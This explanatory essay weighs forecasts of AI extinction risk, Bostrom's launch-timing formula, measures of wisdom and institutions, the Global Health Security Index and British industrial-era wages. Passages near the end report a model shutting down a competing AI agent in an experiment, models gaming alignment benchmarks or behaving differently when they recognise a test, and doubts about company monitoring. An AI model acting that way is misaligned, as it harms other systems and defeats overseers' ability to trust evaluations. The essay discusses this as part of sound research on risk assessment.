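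Judging a society by its ability to steer becomes a rival to expected value for anyone who thinks people should direct their own future even when they do it badly. Suppose a superintelligence could guide humanity to the better plan with certainty and no delay. In the example, that is worth 100 units, more than any period of reflection. Someone who would still refuse the offer treats self-direction as part of what makes a future good. She could add a bonus to the calculation for futures that people choose for themselves, but she would have to say how many units it was worth, and a pluralist would doubt that any such number exists. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether political participation would keep its value if citizens' votes only made things worse, or whether people would come to find it quaint.

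## Are the probabilities good enough to calculate with?

Bostrom's wait of 7.3 years assumes a 50 percent chance that a launch today would kill everyone. He also tries other starting risks, but does not say which is right. The largest attempt to get such estimates from people with some relevant expertise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022.

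### Four months of argument

The institute recruited 89 experts on AI and other threats, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. Participants wrote out their reasons, joined teams, and revised their forecasts after reading each other's arguments. Because no one could be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, the organisers paid for persuasive reasons and for accurate guesses about what other participants would forecast.

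According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent.

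Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think it more likely that participants looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when the events were too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

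The format may also be to blame. In comments on the announcement, participants recalled being in teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting over a week for feedback. About half of the experts (51 percent) dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42 percent had been to an effective altruism meetup, where existential risk is a common topic, versus 9 percent of the superforecasters.

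The wording of the questions may have mattered more than any of this. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as a percentage, their median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect the participants less, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a small fraction of the effect could be larger than the eightfold gap on AI.

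### The forecasts that have come due

Some of the organisers had expected trouble. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, wrote three months before the tournament that existential risk suits such contests badly, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that reveal much about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines the feedback so far, which covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

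| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Someone who started with equal trust in both groups should now trust the experts more about AI progress. The Olympiad result alone favours them by a factor of 3.7 (8.6 divided by 2.3). Together, the four results would favour them by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same general progress in language models lies behind them all, so the real factor is much lower. The results also don't test the experts' judgment about whether AI will kill everyone.

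The experts did worse on climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were less wrong about AI but more wrong about carbon capture. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions.

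Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. This is a reason for caution about the launch model, because nobody has a trend to extend when estimating the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone.

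The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held any particular view of long-run risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The results therefore give almost no guidance on whether to believe 3 percent or 0.38 percent. But the test was weak, because the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so events in 2024 could do little to show which group is right about 2100.

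### Newer forecasts, and newer misses

Events seem to have changed forecasters' minds where argument did not. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, and the median expert gave 9 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups give an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree it exists before 2100. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects AGI in 2047, slightly sooner than the median expert, who expects it in 2050. The median expert's forecast, on the same condition, gives a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance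 by 2065. The people and the questions differ from those of 2022, so the comparison is rough.

Experts in the same survey predicted the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. By May 8, before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's first report on this panel, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics.

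In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of these problems by the end of the year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post based partly on conversations with the institute's staff, lists this among many underestimates of AI progress and offers two explanations. The first is that progress on different AI abilities is correlated, so the many failures may amount to one piece of bad luck, and forecasts may do better from now on. The second is that the forecasters' usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts slightly, may not suit AI. The second explanation looks stronger each year that forecasters keep underestimating progress.

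Forecasts of a rapid technological transition could be biased even if forecasts in other areas are accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved forecasts, which generally matched how often events happened but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Specialists also revise their dates. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026).

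AI systems may eventually supply better forecasts. In September 2026 they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But the launch model requires a conditional forecast, the chance of extinction *if* someone launches today. AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten. The institute is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a superintelligence.

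### Putting the disagreement into the formula

If safety work cuts the risk by 20 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives these waits:

| Chance that a launch today kills everyone | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Below about 9.8% | None |
| 20% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 7.3 years |
| 90% | 9.9 years |

If the starting risk is above the 9.8 percent threshold, doubling it adds 3.1 years to the wait before launch, because safety work takes that long to halve the risk. People who put the risk at 20 and 90 percent therefore disagree by less than seven years about the launch date, and they agree that launching now would be a mistake. The most important disagreement is whether the risk is above or below 9.8 percent.

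The tournament's medians are both below that line, but they are estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, not of the risk of launching a superintelligence today. They allow for the possibility that nobody builds one and for all the safety work people do first, so they don't imply that experts and superforecasters should favour an immediate launch. Suppose an expert thinks a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, expects the risk to fall by 20 percent a year, and expects the launch in about twelve and a half years. She would report a risk of 3 percent, but on her assumptions the best wait is 7.3 years.

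Her answer also depends on the rate of safety progress, and moderate progress, as before, justifies the longest wait. With the starting risk fixed at 50 percent, the formula gives:

| Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 9.8% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |

The wait is zero until progress reaches about 2.3 percent a year, climbs to a peak of about 9.6 years at 7 or 8 percent, and then falls. A minister who hears that safety research is going more slowly than expected therefore can't tell from that alone whether to wait longer. If the rate has dropped from 20 to 5 percent, she should wait a year and a half more. If it has dropped to 1 percent, the model gives her no reason to wait at all, and she should launch at even odds of killing everyone. (Many people would take that last result as a reason to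 doubt the model.)

If we treat AGI as the system awaiting launch, its timeline matters less than one might expect. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 20 percent a year. A system that arrived in 2029 would still carry a risk of about 26 percent, and the best plan would be to hold it back for another 4.3 years. One that arrived in 2039 would carry a risk of 2.7 percent, and the best plan under the formula would be to launch it immediately, as it would be for an arrival in 2050 or 2065. On these assumptions, the pause is the same whichever date in the experts' middle range is right, and forecasters would do better to concentrate on the chance of an arrival before about 2034.

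### A guide to research, or no answer

Defenders of calculation can say that a model is meant to show how the answer depends on the assumptions. Without one, few people would guess that a dispute over 2050 or 2065 matters so little, or that slower safety progress can justify either a longer or a shorter wait. The model can also estimate the value of learning the true risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that an official thinks the risk of launching today is equally likely to be 5 or 50 percent, and that it falls by 20 percent a year in both cases. Without more information, she should use the average, 27.5 percent, and launch after 4.6 years, which gives each person 1,129 expected years of life. If researchers could tell her today which figure is right, she would launch at once if it were 5 percent and wait 7.3 years if it were 50. The average would then be 1,194 expected years, so the information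 is worth 65 years of life per person.

She can also calculate the value of learning the rate of safety progress. If she knows the starting risk is 50 percent but thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 20 percent a year, learning the rate is worth about 31 years per person. With these figures, research on the starting risk is worth about twice as much, and either value would justify an enormous research budget.

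These sums need yet another probability, the even chance between 5 and 50 percent, and nobody has evidence for that one either. Suppose the official gives the higher figure a 10 percent chance instead. The average risk is then 9.5 percent, just below the threshold, so she should launch today. Changing only the weight she gives the higher figure has cut the wait from more than four years to nothing. Imprecise probabilities describe her position more accurately, but if the range includes both cases, she can't get a launch date from them.

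Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mostly about philosophy and history, such as whether intelligence needs a biological basis and whether technological progress keeps accelerating. If the same is true of extinction, more data, such as benchmark scores, may not resolve the disagreement. The superforecasters recently changed their minds about timelines after a run of surprising results, which suggests that data can help there. It is harder to say what results would change minds about extinction.

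The sceptic seems right that the model cannot be used to set a launch date at present. But even when the starting risk is unknown, launching too early can be a worse mistake than waiting too long. If the real risk is 50 percent and falls by 20 percent a year, each person loses 359 expected years by launching at once, compared with the best plan. If the real risk is 5 percent, each person loses 169 by waiting 7.3 years. An official who doesn't know which figure is right therefore has some reason to wait, even if she gives no weight to future generations. She loses that reason if safety work is making almost no progress.

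### What could settle it

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. They include the state of AI, labour force participation in rich countries, and the share of the American economy from software and information services. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to see whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead hold different views of existential risk from everyone else. If the best of them agreed on a starting risk well above the threshold, the formula would become much more useful. If their views of the risk were as scattered as before, even after the resolution of questions on which worried and unworried participants had made clearly different predictions, the sceptic's case would be much stronger.

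Whether 2030 is soon enough depends on the disputed probabilities. The official who gave even odds to 5 and 50 percent would not launch for 4.6 years anyway, so decisive evidence in four years would arrive before her launch and would still be worth 22 expected years per person. The official who gave the higher figure only a 10 percent chance would lose 41 expected years per person by waiting for that evidence.

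The tournament's long-run forecasts do not isolate the rate of safety progress, so estimating it needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers could run the same hard tests on each new generation of systems and see how quickly failures become rarer, although a system that hid its flaws would make progress look faster than it was. A rough estimate would be enough. If the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by anywhere from 5 to 50 percent a year, it is best to wait at least 3.9 years. If the starting risk is 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than about 9 percent a year. A rate of 5 percent would therefore justify waiting almost nine years at the higher starting risk, but not waiting at all at the lower one.

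## Can wisdom, values and institutions be measured?

Engineers can estimate how fast AI systems are becoming safer by giving each new one the same tests. How to test whether a government is wise, or whether citizens will cooperate in an emergency, is less obvious. But social scientists have been quantifying such qualities for decades, and COVID-19 was a severe test of some of their measures.

A good measure must be reliable, meaning it gives about the same result when repeated, and valid, meaning it measures what its users think it does. A tape measure gives a reliable figure for head size, but head size is not a valid measure of intelligence. Most disagreement about scores for wisdom and institutions is about validity.

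### Scoring wise reasoning

Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin started the first psychological research on wisdom in the 1980s. They defined it as expert knowledge about the basic matters of life. *Looking Beyond Linear* describes their test, the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, in which people think aloud about a difficult life problem and raters score the transcripts on five criteria:

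- factual knowledge about the problem
- knowledge of how to deal with it
- attention to the history, culture and circumstances of the people involved
- acceptance that people have different values and goals
- recognition and handling of uncertainty

In a well-known problem from the test, a fifteen-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Someone who replies only that this would be wrong gets a low score. They could score higher by asking whether she is seriously ill or lives where such marriages are common, and by acknowledging that her feelings may change.

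The psychologist Igor Grossmann developed a similar method that focuses on conflicts between people. Participants read about a dispute and say how they expect it to develop. Raters score the answers for signs of wise reasoning, such as admitting the limits of one's knowledge, seeing the dispute from several sides and searching for a compromise. In a sample of Americans, Grossmann and his colleagues found that people with higher scores were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships, while more intelligent people were no more satisfied than others.

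Raters agree moderately well. In *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom*, participants' Berlin scores ran from 1.80 to 5.10, with a standard deviation of 0.91. Overall reliability was above 0.70, where 1 means perfect consistency. At exactly 0.70, the standard error of one person's score is 0.91 × √(1 − 0.70), or about 0.5. Someone who scored 3.2 might then have a true score anywhere from about 2.2 to 4.2. Scores this precise can be used to compare large groups, but not to choose a person for high office.

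The same researchers also scored the answers on Chinese criteria of wisdom. The student raters did not agree well on one of these, "spirituality of disengagement", probably because they found it hard to understand. The researchers replaced the students with a psychology professor and an editor, both in their thirties, who agreed closely. So reliability depended on finding raters who understood wisdom in the same way, which would be a problem for any score that people from many cultures must accept.

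Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, compared the Berlin test with three questionnaires and warned that a researcher's choice of measure may strongly influence the results. When questionnaires ask people to rate themselves, wise people may score too low because they are more aware of their faults than foolish people are.

It is also unclear whether people who reason wisely in a laboratory act wisely outside it. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* points out that people reason more wisely about a problem when they imagine it happening to someone else. A minister facing a rival's ultimatum is dealing with her own problem, and strong emotion may keep her from using what she knows. Grossmann's results concern private life, so they do not show that a cabinet of people who score highly on wisdom tests would govern well. The cabinet's decisions would also depend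 on who was willing to speak up and who could overrule whom.

AI systems widen the gap between words and conduct. The nearest thing to a wisdom test for them is probably *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares models with people on questionnaires, tests and games from six areas of research on rationality. But someone can pursue a foolish aim rationally. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself. This would be especially misleading with the Berlin test, because language models have learned from a vast amount of text in which people acknowledge uncertainty and other points of view. A model might therefore produce an excellent transcript and still give bad advice. A more convincing test would put the model in charge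 of a long simulated project and record how soon it changes course when the evidence goes against its plan.

### Turning opinions into indices

The best-known source on values is the World Values Survey, whose interviewers ask people in dozens of countries whether most people can be trusted or one needs to be very careful. A country's trust score is the percentage who say that most people can be trusted. These scores can be hard to compare, because a villager may be thinking of her neighbours and a city-dweller of strangers. Answers about confidence in the government are even harder to interpret, because people under a dictatorship may be afraid to answer honestly. Still, trust scores have been consistent with behaviour when researchers compared the two. When researchers handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets in 40 countries, recipients tried to contact the owner more often in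 countries with higher trust scores.

The Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) in Sweden asks several experts on each country to rate, for example, how fair its elections were. A statistical model then adjusts for some experts being stricter than others and gives less weight to those whose ratings look unreliable. V-Dem's index of electoral democracy combines five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression and the right to vote. The index is the average of two numbers, a weighted average of the five components and their product.

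Suppose one country scores 0.7 on everything, while another scores 0.1 for clean elections and 0.9 for the rest. Clean elections have a weight of a quarter, so both countries have a weighted average of 0.70. The product of the scores is 0.17 for the first country and 0.07 for the second. The final score is the mean of the weighted average and the product, which is 0.43 for the first country and 0.38 for the second. The countries would tie if only the average counted, and the first would score more than twice as high if only the product did. No observation can show which formula is right, because the choice depends on whether free speech can make up for rigged elections.

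The experts may also all make the same mistake. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at facts that take little judgement to establish, such as how often rulers lose elections, and found little sign of the recent worldwide decline in democracy that appears in expert ratings. The experts may have become gloomier, or rulers may have learned to weaken democracy in ways that don't show up in simple counts.

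The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine ratings by companies, households and experts into six scores, including government effectiveness and control of corruption. For most of the indicators' history, the compilers set each year's world average to zero. A score therefore showed how a government compared with others, and no score would have changed if every government had become worse by the same amount. During a transition that strains all institutions at once, a shared decline is the change people would most need to know about. The ratings may also reflect wealth, because people tend to assume that rich countries are well run.

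Even perfect indices would not answer someone who thinks the goods they measure are incommensurable.

### The best-prepared country in the world

In October 2019, shortly before the first cases of COVID-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. They used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, and gave each country a score out of 100. The questions covered prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", meaning political and social conditions that make a country more vulnerable. The average score was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, while New Zealand was 35th with 54.

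The United States went on to record more than a million COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared the scores with deaths per million up to July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, so countries that looked better prepared had, if anything, more deaths. The World Health Organization's own assessment, the Joint External Evaluation, was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.37. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, which shows that agreement between two measures proves little. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published attempts to check the index against the pandemic concluded that it had failed.

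In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries more carefully, covering the period up to September 2021. They estimated infections and deaths per infection, adjusted them for conditions that governments cannot easily change, such as age, altitude and season, and looked for links with 28 other factors. Preparedness scores had no meaningful link with either outcome. Burundi and the Dominican Republic, for example, had low scores but did well. Countries where people trusted each other and their government had fewer infections, though not fewer deaths per infection. If the link is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people might have prevented 40 percent of the world's infections. Doing the same for trust in government might have prevented 13 percent.

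Bollyky and colleagues say that their study was not designed to find causes, so those figures do not establish that trust led to better outcomes. Low trust between people was closely associated with inequality and corruption, either of which might have caused the worse outcomes. The survey answers also date from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after seeing how their country was coping, and its success may have produced some of their trust.

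### What the early critics missed

A country that is good at detecting disease also finds and reports more of its deaths, so the early comparisons made countries look worse for having one of the abilities the index measures. Rich countries also tend to have both high scores and old populations, and COVID-19 killed mainly old people.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, allowed for both problems in 183 countries. To avoid relying on reported cases, they used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They then calculated

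ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected if people of each age had died at the American rate

Suppose an old country has 20,000 excess deaths but would have had 25,000 at American rates, while a young country of the same size has 10,000 but would have had 5,000. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.8 for the old country and 2 for the young one, so the old country did much better for the age of its population, despite having twice as many deaths.

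The correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths once age was taken into account. The link remained after an adjustment for national income. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that, with income held constant, reported deaths after 300 days were 3 percent higher for each additional 10 percent on the index. With unreported deaths included, deaths were 7 percent lower, and with an adjustment for age as well, they were 10 percent lower. Only the last result was statistically significant, and only barely.

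The early critics had also judged too soon. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that the correlation between scores and deaths in Britain and the larger European Union countries was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

This is only a partial defence of the index. Ledesma and colleagues used one institute's estimates of excess deaths, and the link disappeared when they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead. Many poor countries do not keep full records of deaths, so modellers have to guess. In countries that scored below 40, the institute's estimates were generally two to three times those of the World Health Organization. As a reason to prefer the higher figures, Ledesma and colleagues cite a study of dead bodies in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as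 the official count. But a verdict on the index shouldn't depend so heavily on the countries with the worst data. Three of the eight authors also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index, though the authors declared no competing interests.

Bollyky and colleagues used estimates from the same institute, corrected for unreported deaths and adjusted for age, so those corrections cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree. The results probably differ partly because Bollyky's team analysed infections per person and deaths per infection separately. A factor that slightly lowers both may be hard to detect in either, especially under the strict threshold used when testing 28 factors. Its effect can still be detectable in deaths per person, which are the product of the two.

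### What the index left out

The United States also ranked first in the 2021 index, but its risk environment ranked only 30th among 57 high-income countries. It came 41st on age-adjusted deaths. Ledesma and colleagues blame states that followed different strategies, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public. The country had excellent laboratories and plans but did not use them well. Its strengths in other categories hid this weakness in the overall score.

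Government effectiveness, one component of the index, had a correlation of −0.60 with age-adjusted deaths, so it accounted for about 36 percent of the variation between countries, compared with 15 percent for the full index. The risk environment was the only category that still predicted deaths when Ledesma and colleagues used the other two sets of estimates. This seems to be good evidence that institutions matter and that people can measure them, at least roughly. But Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link between government effectiveness and either of their outcomes. Researchers agree that a list of laboratories and plans was not enough, but not on whether the missing factor was trust or competent government.

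Defenders say that the index was an inventory of resources, not a forecast. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected it to predict one pandemic. But governments consult such an inventory to find out whether the preparations will work, and the label "best prepared" sounds like a prediction that they will.

### Scoring countries for AI

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a similar index for AI. Melina (2024) introduced it in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, warning that AI could endanger 33 percent of jobs in advanced economies. The documentation for the *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* lists the indicators for 174 economies under four headings: digital infrastructure, education and labour markets, innovation and trade, and regulation and ethics. The IMF rescales each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets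 1, averages the indicators under each heading, and then averages the four headings.

Singapore scored 0.80, Denmark 0.78, the United States 0.77 and China 0.63, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. These differences can be smaller than the effect of a single odd indicator. Fixed telephone lines are one of ten indicators under digital infrastructure, so a country that went from the fewest lines to the most would gain 0.025, more than twice the gap between Denmark and the United States.

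The "regulation and ethics" score is based entirely on opinions about how well the law adapts to digital business and on ratings of government effectiveness and citizens' voice. None of the indicators covers whether a country can test a dangerous model, stop its release or respond to an accident, so a country with none of these abilities could still rank first.

The IMF acknowledges that the index measures readiness to adopt AI, advises against using it to rank countries, and warns that nobody yet knows which institutions an economy full of AI will need. Because rich countries dominate the top of the list, World Bank researchers have compared each country's score with the score its economic structure would predict. This comparison is a better way to credit governments for their efforts, but it still measures only readiness to adopt AI.

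### The same rating for different reasons

Company reports come closer to measuring preparation for dangerous AI. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. In one controlled experiment, a model had shut down a competing AI agent.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the rating. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal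 a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker.

The reason for a low rating matters because it determines how long the rating will last. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, that tries to, and that gets past the safeguards. (The figures are invented.)

| | Company A | Company B |
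|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is capable enough | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that it tries, if capable | 50% | 2% |
| Chance that safeguards fail, if it tries | 20% | 10% |
| Risk today | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk if the chance of sufficient capability rises to 80% | 8% | 0.16% |

Both companies could truthfully report the same low risk today. After a year or two of progress, A's models would be 50 times as dangerous as B's, although neither company had become more careless. Judging preparation requires the second and third rows, for which evidence is poorest.

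In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, this time from AI that automates research. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report, which rated a similar risk "very low". It said in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

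These reviews have limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe theirs as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing from the review. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that each company's policy determines how much access outside evaluators get. When METR published its November findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted the most important evidence.

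### What a measure would have to predict

A preparedness score should predict outcomes that its makers did not use to build it, in a crisis that came later. It should also predict them better than a readily available measure such as national income, which is hard to do. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found a rank correlation of −0.69 between income per person and age-adjusted excess deaths in a selection of countries. This is a stronger link than Ledesma and colleagues found for a security index that took more than two years to prepare, though the comparison is rough because the samples and methods differ.

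Governments could test institutional scores on small events, since nobody can wait for several AI catastrophes to find out which scores predict them. For example, they might stage unannounced exercises in which a regulator has to stop the release of a faulty model, and record how many hours it takes. If countries with high scores were no faster than the rest, the score would not be measuring the ability to respond. A wisdom test for officials would need a similar check, such as whether high scorers admit failed policies sooner. If a score kept passing such checks, that would be good evidence that the quality behind it can be measured.

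A score can become a less accurate measure once people have a reason to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* rankings in 2021 after investigators found that staff had improperly changed data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. A preparedness index can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. The Global Health Security Index relies on public information, so a ministry can gain points by publishing a plan that nobody has rehearsed. If grants depended on the score, most ministries would publish such plans, and having one would reveal very little about a country's preparedness.

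AI developers face the same problem with their own tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report their models' results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game the benchmarks. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about what an evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, although one might expect the reverse. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better outside them. For now, a regulator could use such scores to choose the safer of two models, but they would be a poor guide to whether either was safe enough to release.

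## What the Industrial Revolution shows when figures and testimony disagree

Nobody can yet check a score for AI preparedness against the outcome of the transition. The Industrial Revolution is long over, yet historians still disagree about how it affected British workers. *The Standard of Living debate and Britain's industrial revolution* (Koot, 2012) traces the argument back to the early nineteenth century, when the poet Robert Southey and the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay took opposite sides. Econlib notes that people now argue less about whether industrialisation raised living standards than about when it did.

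Optimists have relied mainly on wages and prices. Pessimists relied at first on what people said about their own lives, though some now have statistics of their own. If the two sides disagree only because the data are poor, better statistics should eventually settle the matter. But testimony may also record losses that wage figures could not include.

### What wages could buy

A real wage is what a worker's pay will buy, so historians calculate it by dividing money earnings by a price index. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson collected the full-time annual earnings of men in eighteen occupations in England and Wales, and built a price index from earlier ones. In that index, prices rose 72.5 percent between about 1790 and the end of the Napoleonic Wars, then fell to about 7 percent below their starting level. According to Koot's summary, real earnings rose 64 percent for farm labourers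 and 99 percent for all manual workers between 1781 and 1851, mostly after 1820. Even after allowances for unemployment, migration and the drawbacks of industrial towns, manual workers gained more than 86 percent.

Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, found a much smaller gain. He included women and estimated earnings in more than 20 occupations or industries that employed about 80 percent of wage earners. His price index gave different weights to many goods and added others, such as potatoes, milk and oatmeal. Prices fell 37 percent in his index between the early 1810s and about 1850, compared with 51 percent in the earlier index. An unchanged money wage would therefore buy 59 percent more by his index and 104 percent more by the earlier one.

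Feinstein estimated that workers' real earnings rose only about 30 percent from the 1780s to the 1850s. He then adjusted for changes that wage figures leave out. The average worker had more dependants to feed, which reduced the gain by about 10 percentage points. Crowded and unhealthy towns reduced it by another 3 to 8 points, and cuts in poor relief by about 2. The average working-class family was therefore only 10 to 15 percent better off after some 75 years.

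The lower figures seem better supported. Lindert and Williamson later cut their estimate of the gain between 1819 and 1859 from 84 to 62 percent. Gregory Clark produced a price index that implies larger gains than Feinstein's, but Robert Allen, in *Pessimism preserved*, combined the best parts of the two indexes and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. But Clark still has supporters, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf have also published estimates well above Feinstein's.

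### Who got the gains

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares wages with output per worker. Its title refers to Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that manufacturers were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) corrects one of Allen's figures and lists the competing wage estimates.

| Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Rise |
|---|---|
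| Output per worker, as Allen gives it | 46% |
| Output per worker, as Crafts corrects it | 39% |
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5% |

Wages fell far behind output in Feinstein's figures, but kept up with it or grew slightly faster in Clark's. Allen, who uses Feinstein's earnings figures, calculates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about 50 percent by the middle of the nineteenth, while the profit share rose from 20 to over 40 percent.

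Crafts objects that Allen used the wrong prices to work out these shares. A worker cares about the price of bread, but what a mill owner pays in wages, as a share of his income, depends on the price of cloth. Cloth was getting cheaper quickly, so a wage that bought little more bread could still equal a growing quantity of cloth. Labour's share is

labour's share = (money wage / price of output) / output per worker

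If the calculation uses the price of everything Britain produced instead of the cost of living, labour's share of income rises from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860. The share going to profits still rises, but at the expense of landlords.

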